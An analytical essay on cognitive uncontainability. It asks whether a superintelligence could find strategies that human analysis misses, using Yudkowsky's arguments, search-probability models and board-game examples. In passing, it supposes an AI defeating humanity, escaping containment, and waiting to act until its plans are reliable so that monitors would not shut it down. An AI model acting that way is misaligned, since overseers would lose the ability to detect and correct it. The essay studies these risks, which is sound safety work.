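# Whether a superintelligence can find strategies that human analysis leaves out

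## What the argument says and where it comes from

In AI safety, cognitive uncontainability is the condition in which one reasoner cannot imagine, or search through, everything that another might do. The term comes from an argument about superintelligence, an agent that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all cognitive tasks but is still limited by physical law and finite computing power. According to the argument, if people try to work out what such an agent could do and fail to think of a dangerous plan, their failure is weak evidence that none exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument most of its present form between 2008 and 2015.

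The standard illustration is cooling a house. Someone in the tenth century, asked how people in the twentieth would do it, would understand the problem and could offer sensible answers, such as building where the weather is cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. Thinking longer along the same lines would not lead them to the air conditioner. They don't know that the pressure of a gas is related to its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor, and an air conditioner depends on both. Even if they drew a correct blueprint by luck, they would have no reason to expect the machine to produce cold air until someone explained the physics.

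### Terms

The argument treats planning as search. The search space of a problem is the set of all plans, moves or designs open to an agent. A workable strategy is a plan that would achieve the agent's goal if the agent carried it out, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A bounded analysis is a judgement of what an agent could do, made by reasoners with limited time, knowledge and computing power. The tenth-century list of cooling methods was a bounded analysis, and so is every human assessment of what an AI system might do.

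Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, describes planning as hitting a tiny target in a huge space. A Toyota Corolla has something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them make a car. He proposes to measure the strength of any process that hits such targets by counting the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached, by its own order of preference, and comparing them with the whole space:

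power in bits = log₂ (number of all possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

A process that hits a one-in-a-million target shows about 20 bits of optimisation. One reader objected that by this measure the best method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky had already accounted for this in his post by using the word "intelligence" only for efficient optimisation, which is optimisation power divided by the resources used. He concedes that nobody can measure optimisation exactly outside small, formal domains. A reasoner has a search advantage over another if it can find workable strategies with fewer trials or examine more candidates.

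A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and if its known rules do not let them easily rule outcomes out. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an overview page on the wiki where Yudkowsky developed much of this vocabulary, instead calls a problem rich if adding computing power yields improvements, large or small, on the best solution so far. A problem fails this second test if its only good answer is inaccessible and all the others are equally bad, because comparing the bad answers gives no clue to where the good one is. An advanced agent might do no better than a human on such a problem. Yet the problem can easily be too large to search and too poorly understood for people to rule outcomes out, which makes it rich by the first definition. One of the argument's premises depends on this difference.

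Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and the domain. A chess novice cannot imagine everything a top program might play, but knows that the program will not physically knock over the board. A program can also be uncontainable while being less competent than people overall, because it may surprise them by searching a part of the space that they handle badly. Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence of superior ability, and Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are cases of this kind.

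An agent is strongly cognitively uncontainable when it uses facts unknown to its observers, who would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to stay safe by inspecting an agent's plans before approving them. A competent inspector can spot a clever new plan that relies on familiar facts, but if the plan relies on unfamiliar ones, the inspector is in the position of the tenth-century reader, who sees a drawing of some pipes and a motor and cannot tell that the design would work.

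### Predicting the win without the moves

People can be unsure of a stronger agent's next action and still be fairly sure of the outcome it will bring about. This is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

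Yudkowsky's usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could predict that it would steer the game towards winning positions, but not which moves it would make, since anyone who could predict its moves could play just as well by making them.

A thought experiment distinguishes this state from plain ignorance. A spectator who knows nothing about chess assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves, the spectator can assign 5% to each and be perfectly calibrated. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The spectator's forecasts for the two players are identical on every turn, but the spectator should expect very different results from them. An odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder because it was chosen at random, while an odd move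 by Deep Blue is probably better than it looks because Deep Blue's search rated it above all the others.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gives a more everyday example. A friend is driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn, but can predict that they will arrive, given that the friend wants to get there and knows the streets. One reader of the post objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole by a route nobody can calculate. Another replied that the odds at each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but that predicting who will win Kasparov's game requires knowing what he is trying to do, not just the odds on each of his moves.

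A third reader compared the situation to a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, and there is nothing mysterious about that. The same reader said that people expect Kasparov to beat ordinary masters because he has a record of doing so. This remark is the more awkward one for the argument, because a superintelligence has no record, so a forecast that it will achieve its goal must rest on something else. Anyone who makes such a forecast also assumes that a workable strategy exists. Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds for assuming this, because a game of chess starts from near equality and somebody often wins, but for an arbitrary goal in the world there may be no such strategy.

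### The premises

In these terms, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Real problems mostly lie in rich domains.
2. In a rich domain, workable strategies probably exist among the options that people have not examined.
3. An agent with a search advantage is more likely than people are to find one of them.
4. Therefore a list of the strategies that people can think of does not bound what such an agent can do.

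The conclusion concerns only what a list can establish, though people sometimes use it to support broader claims. It doesn't give a probability that the agent succeeds, or settle whether the agent would want to harm anybody. Yudkowsky addresses that second question with separate arguments.

The first premise is supported by the claim that things in the real world are entangled with one another. Chess has fixed rules as a formal game, but a player in a real match can also bribe the referee, drug the opponent, switch the pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Even tic-tac-toe, which people can play perfectly, stops being a closed problem if the machine playing it can turn its own transistors into a radio.

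"Almost all real domains might be rich" is too loose a claim to test, so Yudkowsky's wiki gives an operational version. It holds that people should assign a probability of at least 1/3 to cognitive uncontainability for every superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, a machine that only reports whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. The 1/3 is a minimum subjective probability and was not calculated. It is compatible with believing there is a 2/3 chance that people could contain a particular system, but not with being certain that they could. Yudkowsky leaves open the hardest case for his own side, an AI in a computational sandbox with no rich output channel, and asks whether the highest reasonable confidence in having contained it is more like 20% or 80%.

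The second premise needs its own evidence, because a large space may contain no workable strategy. Yudkowsky argues partly that some domains are visibly full of unknown pathways. His example is human psychology, which is complicated and which people have already learned to exploit in ways that often came as a surprise. He also generalizes from history. People in the tenth century could not have determined the limits of what people in the twentieth could do, although both were biological *Homo sapiens*, and he asks why the present generation thinks it is the first to know the true laws of the universe.

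The historical comparison is strong evidence that unexamined strategies exist, but much weaker evidence about how an agent finds them. Human brains hardly changed between the tenth century and the twentieth, so better brains cannot explain the air conditioner. In between, people spent a thousand years running experiments, building instruments and accumulating records. An agent that wants to use facts nobody knows must either infer them from existing data or run the experiments.

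How plausible the third premise is depends on which definition of richness is used. If a rich domain is merely one that is too big to search and too poorly understood to bound, a stronger searcher may gain nothing, as in the flat valley. If a rich domain is one where more computing power keeps improving the solution, the third premise is close to true by definition, but defending the first premise then requires showing that real problems are like this. Even if they are, the size of the benefit depends on how common workable strategies are and how many candidates each side can try, so estimating it takes a probability model.

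A reader of the Arbital overview raised a related complaint: Yudkowsky seems to switch between discussing extremely powerful agents and discussing a situation where most of the difficulty comes from systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The premises are easiest to accept for extremely powerful agents, but the evidence available for testing them comes from systems with uneven abilities.

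### From the 2008 posts to the 2025 book

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised this worry in 1960, before the current vocabulary existed. He wrote that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Yampolskiy (2019) quotes the line at the start of a paper on the unpredictability of AI, which offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't settle whether people can predict outcomes or put limits on them.

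Yudkowsky began setting out the idea in a series of blog posts in the autumn of 2008. *Expected Creative Surprises* appeared on 24 October and *Belief in Intelligence* the next day. The first post contrasts the creative unpredictability of an intelligent player with the noise of a random number generator. Its example is a chess player built from Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov, which is an earlier version of RandomBlue.

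The idea of strong uncontainability already appears in the comments on *Optimization*, seven years before it had that name. One reader objected that a car-maker has the concepts to describe the car he wants, while people who set off a superintelligence would lack the concepts to describe what comes after. Yudkowsky replied that the agent is still only finding new paths to the same goals. People who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes have the same goal as the candle-maker, but they reach it using physics that no early candle-maker suspected.

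Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised a different point under the same post. He argued that one can explain any behaviour as optimising something unless there is some restriction on what preferences a system might have. Yudkowsky answered that calling a system an optimiser is justified when it lets people predict outcomes, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising to them than others. MIRI published their long debate about AI, which covered a wider disagreement, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

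The Arbital pages of 2015 supplied the definitions and some bold applications. *Advanced agent properties* describes agents that win from a position of great material disadvantage. Its examples are a superhuman Go player that gives a human champion a two-stone handicap, an AI that starts with $1,000 and takes over the stock market in a month, and an AI that defeats the world's combined military forces with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. The Go example is better supported than the other two, although Arbital presents all three as the same kind of feat. Go is a known game with a known record of play, whereas the other two examples assume that a winning strategy exists.

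By 2018 the term had reached a general audience. MIRI's transcript of *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, Yudkowsky's conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, has a section headed "Cognitive uncontainability and instrumental convergence". Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means, such as acquiring resources.

Yudkowsky (2022) stated the conclusion more bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, writing that human ability will not be an upper bound on artificial general intelligence, just as human knowledge of Go did not limit AlphaZero. He also claimed that a sufficiently capable system with any medium-bandwidth channel to the world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power independent of human infrastructure. In his example, the system orders custom proteins by e-mail and persuades someone to mix them, as a first step towards molecular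 machinery.

He calls the story a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If it is, a flaw in this or any other particular plan does not refute the general claim, since a better plan may exist. That inference is fair, but telling a reader who doubts the second premise that the real plan would be better gives them no new evidence. A scenario supports the claim only if its own steps hold up.

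Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2023, when the host of a public talk asked him to sketch a possibility or two. He said that one cannot predict exactly where a smarter chess program will move, and again used the example of the air conditioner. If people in the eleventh century received a design detailed enough to build one, they would still be surprised when cold air came out. He then offered some possibilities anyway, including extreme persuasiveness and synthetic biology, but warned that they get harder to follow the further one goes.

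The most prominent recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", is about how an AI could beat humanity in a fight. In their *Resources for Chapter 6*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". The questions they list for the chapter include the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics.

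### What known laws can rule out

Yudkowsky himself takes a version of that objection seriously. One reason he gives against strong uncontainability is that people know some domains very well. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and understand how they arise from the underlying molecular dynamics, so it is reasonable to believe that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

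Yudkowsky also appeals to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. If some undiscovered physics let travellers reach new places faster than light, civilisations much farther away could have reached Earth by now, and their absence would be harder to explain. Their absence is therefore evidence against such physics, though he calls it weak. It also bears only on abilities whose use would be visible across interstellar distances, which excludes new ways of persuading people or breaking into computers.

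Critics extend the point about known laws. Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (2016), on his site Idle Words, opens with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 MeV, and the physicists needed to know whether the reaction would sustain itself. Those at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a superintelligence may refine physics but very likely won't overturn known laws, so its inventions may look familiar.

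The Los Alamos calculation was a bounded analysis that worked. The physicists derived a limit that covered every way the air might catch fire, rather than listing possible ways and finding none. The argument from uncontainability applies to lists, not to derivations of this kind, and the definition of a rich domain excludes the places where such derivations are easy. The forum post's further claim about familiar-looking inventions is more doubtful. Anybody who knows thermodynamics can say that a machine cooling a house must use energy and put the heat somewhere else, but this constraint, though real, doesn't tell anyone what an air conditioner looks like.

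People also disagree about how quickly a stronger reasoner could learn the facts that people lack. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the theoretical ceiling is very high, because each bit of unpredictable information can eliminate up to half of the probability spread over all the hypotheses under consideration. In 2008 he wrote that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI calls this a prime example of overstating what intelligence alone can achieve. The objection seems a little unfair to Yudkowsky's wording, since he did not claim that general relativity would be the leading hypothesis. Three frames could not make it the leading one, because the relativistic effects on a falling apple are far too small for a webcam to register. But the objection seems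 right about the practical lesson, since a superintelligence that has thought of the right hypothesis may still need an experiment to get the evidence to act on it.

### Where a bounded analysis can fall short

Six limits on human analysis might have caused people to miss a strategy, and a stronger search helps more with some than with others.

1. How many options the analysts examine. They may understand every option perfectly and still have time for only a sliver of them. Speed and good guesses about where to look both help directly.

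2. How many steps ahead they look. A plan can seem bad at the fifth step and prove excellent at the thirtieth, and analysts who stop at the fifth will throw it away.

3. Which facts they are missing. Here the tenth-century reader fails, and going through the same options faster would change nothing.

4. How well they judge the candidates in front of them. People can hold a workable strategy in their hands and discard it. A good deal depends on verification, that is, on checking whether a candidate works by proof, test, simulation or trial in the world. If a check is cheap and reliable, a searcher can afford to be wrong thousands of times. If each check is a risky act that others will notice, it cannot.

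5. How well they model other people. A plan that runs through a negotiation or an election depends on what others do in response, and they may be trying to frustrate it. Better models of people should help, but there may be a skill ceiling, a level of performance beyond which more intelligence brings no further gain.

6. How far ahead anyone can predict the world. In some systems tiny errors of measurement grow until they swamp the forecast, and they do so for every forecaster. In the comments under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay on such systems, one reader replied that a planner can simply choose plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. The reply is a good one wherever such a plan exists, which is once again what the second premise asserts.

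## When a stronger search is more likely to succeed

A simple probability model shows how much a search advantage is worth. Suppose that a share *d* of the candidates open to a searcher is workable, and that the searcher examines *m* of them, picking each one independently of the others. A single candidate fails with probability 1 − *d*, so all *m* fail with probability (1 − *d*)ᵐ. This gives

chance of finding at least one workable candidate = 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵐ

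If one candidate in a billion is workable (*d* = 10⁻⁹) and the searcher examines a million (*m* = 10⁶), its chance of finding a workable one is about 0.1%. Suppose it has guidance, meaning knowledge that makes workable candidates 10,000 times as common among the ones it proposes. The share rises to one in 100,000, so a million candidates contain about ten workable ones, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99.99%. Without guidance, the searcher would need to examine ten billion candidates to do as well.

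Guidance is possible only if the space has some structure, so that the searcher can learn about other candidates by examining one. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, illustrates this with evolution. The proteins behind red and green colour vision are about 96% alike. Chance alone would practically never assemble the green one from nothing, but evolution can reach it fairly easily from the red one. Creationists who calculate the odds of assembling a whole protein in a single random draw ignore this, and so they conclude that evolution could not have found it. The No Free Lunch theorems in computer science show that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Search still works in practice because the problems people care about resemble one another. Similarly, a proof that a problem is intractable in the worst case does not show that the cases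 people care about are intractable.

### Whether there is anything to find

The formula takes for granted that the space contains a workable strategy. If *q* is the probability that it does, then

chance of success = *q* × [1 − (1 − *d*)ᵐ]

where *d* is now the share of workable candidates on the assumption that there are some. If *q* is 5%, the guided searcher succeeds about 5% of the time, and a searcher a million times faster would do no better.

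A large search space does not by itself imply a high *q*. Yudkowsky has argued from the size of the space of possible minds. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, he wrote, then a claim that some mind has a given property has two to the trillionth power chances to be true. Gyges quotes this passage as an example of an argument from counting. We learn little from the number of chances without knowing how likely each one is. For example, there are a vast number of recipes that use ordinary chemical reagents, and none of them turns lead into gold. Creationists cite the size of a space to show that a search must fail, while people who argue for uncontainability can cite it to suggest that a search will succeed. Both inferences require an estimate of how common the workable candidates are and how they are arranged.

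A strategy can also exist even if a particular searcher can't find it. The air conditioner was physically possible in the tenth century, so *q* was 100%, but *d* was practically zero for people who knew nothing about compressors. Because *d* depends on the searcher as well as the problem, a better searcher can find a strategy that a worse one never would.

We can now calculate how much people should learn from failing to think of a plan. Suppose they start out 50% confident that a workable strategy exists, and their search is the unguided one above, which would find such a strategy only 0.1% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, finding nothing should leave their estimate at just under 50%. If their search would have found an existing strategy 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 9%. In tic-tac-toe, where people can check every line of play, it should fall to zero.

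So human failure to find a workable strategy is weak evidence of safety whenever the search was poor. But the failure never makes it more likely that such a strategy exists. Anyone who starts by thinking that one probably doesn't exist should still think so after a poor search has found nothing. To persuade them, a supporter of the argument needs some other kind of evidence.

### Checking the candidates

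A searcher with a workable candidate among a million still has to identify it. In the guided example, about ten of the million are workable. Suppose a test passes all the workable candidates and 1% of the unworkable ones. About 10,000 unworkable candidates pass, so only about 0.1% of the candidates that pass are workable. If the test passes only one unworkable candidate in a million, about one gets through, and about 91% of the candidates that pass are workable.

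A strict test is not enough if the searcher has no guidance about which candidates to propose. When only one candidate in a billion is workable, a test that passes one bad candidate in a million still lets through about a thousand bad plans for every good one. A passing plan has roughly an even chance of working when the share of bad candidates that pass is about the same as the share of proposed candidates that are good. Guidance therefore makes the searcher more likely to find a good candidate and also makes a passing candidate more likely to be good.

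Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for language models that generate many answers and submit one that a test has accepted. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is correct, *t* the chance that the test accepts a correct answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An answer is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and it is accepted at all with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, then after *N* attempts

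chance of submitting a correct answer = (*a* ÷ *s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

As *N* grows, this approaches an upper limit of *a* ÷ *s*. In the example with the 1% test, the searcher has nearly reached that limit of 0.1% after its first thousand candidates, and it gains almost nothing by examining the other 999,000.

Real systems show the same gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, had a 98% chance of producing at least one correct answer on a set of maths problems when given enough attempts, but choosing its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had similarly found that, on two sets of maths problems with no automatic checker, every method of choosing among the answers stopped improving before 100 attempts.

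When a check cannot pass a bad candidate, *f* is zero, so a searcher can keep going until something passes and then trust it. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) contrast proof checkers, which accept a mathematical proof only if it is valid, with software tests, which wrong programs can pass. They found that with ordinary software tests, some weaker models could never match a single attempt by a stronger one, even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong.

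### Where the simple model is too generous

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem in Iyengar's data 27% of the time, so ten independent attempts at equally hard problems should have solved 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because Llama almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helped less than one might hope because it tended to fail on the same problems. A superintelligence might have fewer blind spots, or different ones, but the formula overstates how much repetition helps any searcher that has them.

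Tests share blind spots too. If three tests each pass 1% of bad candidates and their mistakes are unrelated, together they make the one-in-a-million test from the example. But about a third of the wrong answers on one set of maths problems got past at least six of the eight language models that Iyengar examined as judges. In an experiment in *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote its own tests for computer programs, and the tests rested on the same false premise as the wrong programs. On one benchmark, increasing the number of these tests from five to thirty hardly changed how often the system chose a wrong program over a correct one. On another, it reduced these errors only modestly. A planner with a false belief about the world has the same problem if it checks its plans only against that belief.

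A candidate that passes late in a search also deserves less trust than one that passes early. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-examined mathematical solutions that had passed an automatic check. They found that 28% of the passing solutions were wrong when a problem had taken one or two attempts, and 49% when it had taken five to eight. The check was the same, but problems that take more attempts are probably harder, and good solutions to hard problems are rarer, so a larger share of what passes is bad. Two language models acting as judges marked only 24% and 13% of the solutions in the later group as wrong, so each missed at least half of the errors that the experts found.

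A more capable model is wrong less often, but its mistakes are harder to catch, which matters for people who hope to inspect a stronger agent's plans. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs from more capable models than from less capable ones.

### When a plan gets only one try

If trying a plan is easy and harmless, a searcher can find out which plans work by trying them. If only 0.1% of the plans that pass its test work, trying a thousand of them gives it about a 63% chance of at least one success. If it can try only one, its chance is 0.1% however many candidates it considered, so it gains much more from a better test than from more candidates. With the strict test, its chance is 91%.

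Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that after each failed try there is a chance *c* that somebody notices and stops the agent for good. If each try works with probability *r*, then

chance of succeeding before somebody stops it = *r* ÷ [*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*]

The agent succeeds about 1% of the time when *r* is 0.1% and *c* is 10%, and about half the time when both are 0.1%. Close monitoring therefore helps a great deal when an agent's plans are unreliable, but much less when it already knows which plan will work.

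To measure the effect of penalizing mistakes, Stroebl and colleagues gave a model one point for a correct program and deducted points for a wrong program that passed the tests. With a four-point penalty, the best policy for all four models was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing was free. With a large enough penalty, the best policy was not to try at all. If failure would mean being shut down, a capable agent could have the same reason to wait until it had a better way to check its plans. Its inaction would then not show that it was harmless.

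### When defenders search too

So far *d* has been fixed in the model, but other people can lower it. Suppose an agent has found ten workable plans, and defenders have an independent 90% chance of discovering and blocking each one. They block all ten only 35% of the time, so at least one plan still works 65% of the time. If their chance of blocking each plan rises to 99%, that 65% falls to about 10%. People often say that attackers have the advantage because defenders have to block every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

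That advantage shrinks if the agent gets only one try and can't tell which plans the defenders have blocked. In the example with the strict test, 11 plans pass, and ten of them would work without any defense. If the defenders block 90% of those ten, only about one of the 11 still works, and the agent's chance of success falls from 91% to 9%.

Defenders also don't have to find plans one at a time. A general barrier, such as removing the equipment that a whole class of plans requires, blocks plans that nobody has thought of. The side with the better plan may still lose if it lacks the resources to carry it out. The outcome therefore depends on the domain, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show which side these considerations favour in general.

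### What proofs of unpredictability show

Some authors have tried to settle the matter by proof instead of by estimating probabilities. Yampolskiy bases a proof by contradiction on the point that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. He argues that a person who could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

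The proof applies only to people working without help, because someone who has a copy of a chess program can predict its next move by running it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* accordingly says that people lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". The proof also shows only that people cannot predict every decision. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that the principle can fail in a very simple and closed domain, where people may already know the best play.

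Even without these exceptions, the proof is about actions, while safety usually depends on outcomes. If a superintelligence is playing chess and each side has only its king left, we can know it will not win without predicting its moves, because the rules make checkmate impossible. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance at predicting what intelligent systems will do. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computer models whose large-scale behaviour can sometimes be predicted, even though no shortcut can work out their exact behaviour. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe.

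In an essay for a contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another proof, by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program is safe. A program could simulate some other computation and begin to hurt people if that computation ever stops. A perfect safety checker would have to know whether the simulated computation stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every computation. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator. Engineers can still make reliable calculators because they only have to understand the program they are building.

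They also make their own argument about particular systems. They say that no intelligent agent can be certain what it will decide before it has finished deliberating. If people had a simple procedure that predicted with certainty whether the agent would do harm, the agent could run it on itself and learn the result early, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist. They acknowledge that this does not rule out probabilistic predictions, since people often predict their own choices with fair confidence, but they argue that the stakes are too high to rely on a probability without a proven margin of error. That may be a sensible standard for deciding whether to build something, but it concerns how much risk to accept and does not show that the agent has a workable strategy.

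### Possibilities missing from the analysis

Decision theory better describes what goes wrong when analysts leave something out. An analyst begins with a state space, the set of possible states of the world. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, and nearly everyone agrees that analysts should discard dominated actions. Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that this step depends on the choice of state space. If the state space is too small, the analyst wrongly classes some actions as dominated and discards them.

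Suppose a laboratory is choosing whether to guard only against the strategies on its list or also pay for a general barrier that would block unlisted ones. The payoffs in this example are invented.

| | The agent has only listed strategies | The agent has an unlisted strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Guard against the list | 10 | −100 |
| Guard against the list and add the barrier | 9 | 9 |

An analyst who considers only the first column will reject the barrier, because it lowers the payoff by one point with no benefit. Once the second column is included, neither action dominates, and an analyst who maximises expected payoff should buy the barrier if the probability of the second column is above about 0.9%. The practical reason to take unnamed strategies seriously is that leaving them out amounts to giving them a probability of zero, which the laboratory may have no grounds to do.

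Dominitz and Manski also warn about the opposite mistake, which is making the state space too large. It then includes states that credible information rules out, and the analyst keeps actions that should be eliminated. For example, one could add a third column in which the barrier itself somehow causes a disaster, and a fourth in which doing nothing does. With enough such columns, no action dominates any other, so the analyst can't eliminate any of them.

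The two economists also doubt that machines of the current kind will do better than people at choosing a realistic state space. Their main example is missing data. If 67% of people answer a survey and 60% of those say yes, the share of the population who would say yes could be anything from 40% to 73%. Asking more people with the same response rate won't narrow that range. Narrowing it requires a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who didn't answer, and more computing power alone provides neither. A superintelligence might be better at finding other data, but it couldn't calculate that share from the survey alone.

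### When the safety argument is wrong

An analyst can also include every relevant possibility and make a mistake in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

A safety report gives only the first of these quantities, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In their example, the report puts this at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

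One chance in a thousand that a scientific argument is flawed is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. Physicists can make such mistakes even when the stakes are high. Los Alamos, whose calculation about igniting the atmosphere turned out to be right, also designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers knew the relevant theory, but their model left out the reactions that lithium-7 contributed.

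Ord and colleagues argue that if an uncertain argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. They accept that for moderate probabilities, it could just as well be lower than the estimate. They also say that a second, independent argument reduces the problem, because both would have to fail. If each has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million.

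Their examples are mostly about physics, where nothing is trying to exploit the flaw. This matters for P(X given not-A). A particle collider will probably still be harmless if the report on it contains a mistake, but a hostile agent may be looking for the route that a report on containing it missed. Replacing the one in a thousand in the example with one in two raises the overall probability from about one in a million to about one in 2,000. One in two is an assumption, and it would be too high for an agent with no motive to escape or no way to discover the flaw.

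### Whether the argument could justify any fear

The obvious objection to appealing to unnamed strategies is that if nobody has to say how the disaster would happen, the same reasoning could be used to forbid anything. Ord and colleagues respond to a version of this objection, in which critics ask whether their formula would prohibit dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove with complete certainty that it won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way a dropped pencil would do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two tiny risks cancel out.

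That reply also suggests how the argument about superintelligence can avoid the objection. An agent that searches for ways to bring about an outcome makes that outcome more likely than its opposite, so the possibilities don't cancel out as they do with the pencil. Fear of unnamed strategies is therefore reasonable only if some agent has a search advantage and a goal that such a strategy would serve. It also requires some evidence that the domain contains strategies people have missed. A tic-tac-toe opponent, for example, can have both the advantage and the goal, but fearing an unknown strategy would still be a mistake because the game has been fully worked out.

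The objection still applies to anyone who treats every refuted scenario as irrelevant. If workable strategies were common enough for people to find easily, some of the scenarios people have proposed should survive scrutiny. When none do, the estimate of *q* should fall, and by Bayes' theorem it should fall further the more thorough the search was. A supporter can reasonably answer that it should fall only slightly in a domain where people search badly. But the supporter then needs an independent reason to think they do, such as a record of later searchers finding what earlier experts overlooked.

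## Board games: from full search to surprise

Players have studied the best-known board games for centuries, so there is plenty of expert analysis to compare with what later searchers found. The rules define exactly who has won, which makes a strategy easy to check. The games range in size from those a child can search completely to those too large for any computer to ever search completely.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to search in full by hand. Two players can fill its nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and many of those games end early or mirror one another. A patient person can work backwards from the finished boards, marking each position as won, drawn or lost for the player about to move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one, and drawn otherwise. The empty board is a draw.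 Anyone who has done this work can avoid losing, so a superintelligence that keeps to the rules can't do better than draw against them.

### Why nobody can search chess to the end

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In arithmetic, he said, each step follows necessarily from the one before, but in chess no move follows necessarily from another, so no arrangement of gears could choose one. Poe had found the real difficulty, that the possible games branch at every move, but he didn't know that a machine could follow the branches.

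Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how full search could in principle solve chess. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules end every game after a finite number of moves. Every position is therefore a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, as in tic-tac-toe, and working backwards from the ends of games would show which. Two players with unlimited intellect would know the result from the starting position, so they would agree to a draw or one would resign before the first move.

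No real machine can search every line of play in chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a machine calculating one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, but his figures give more than 10¹⁰⁶ years.

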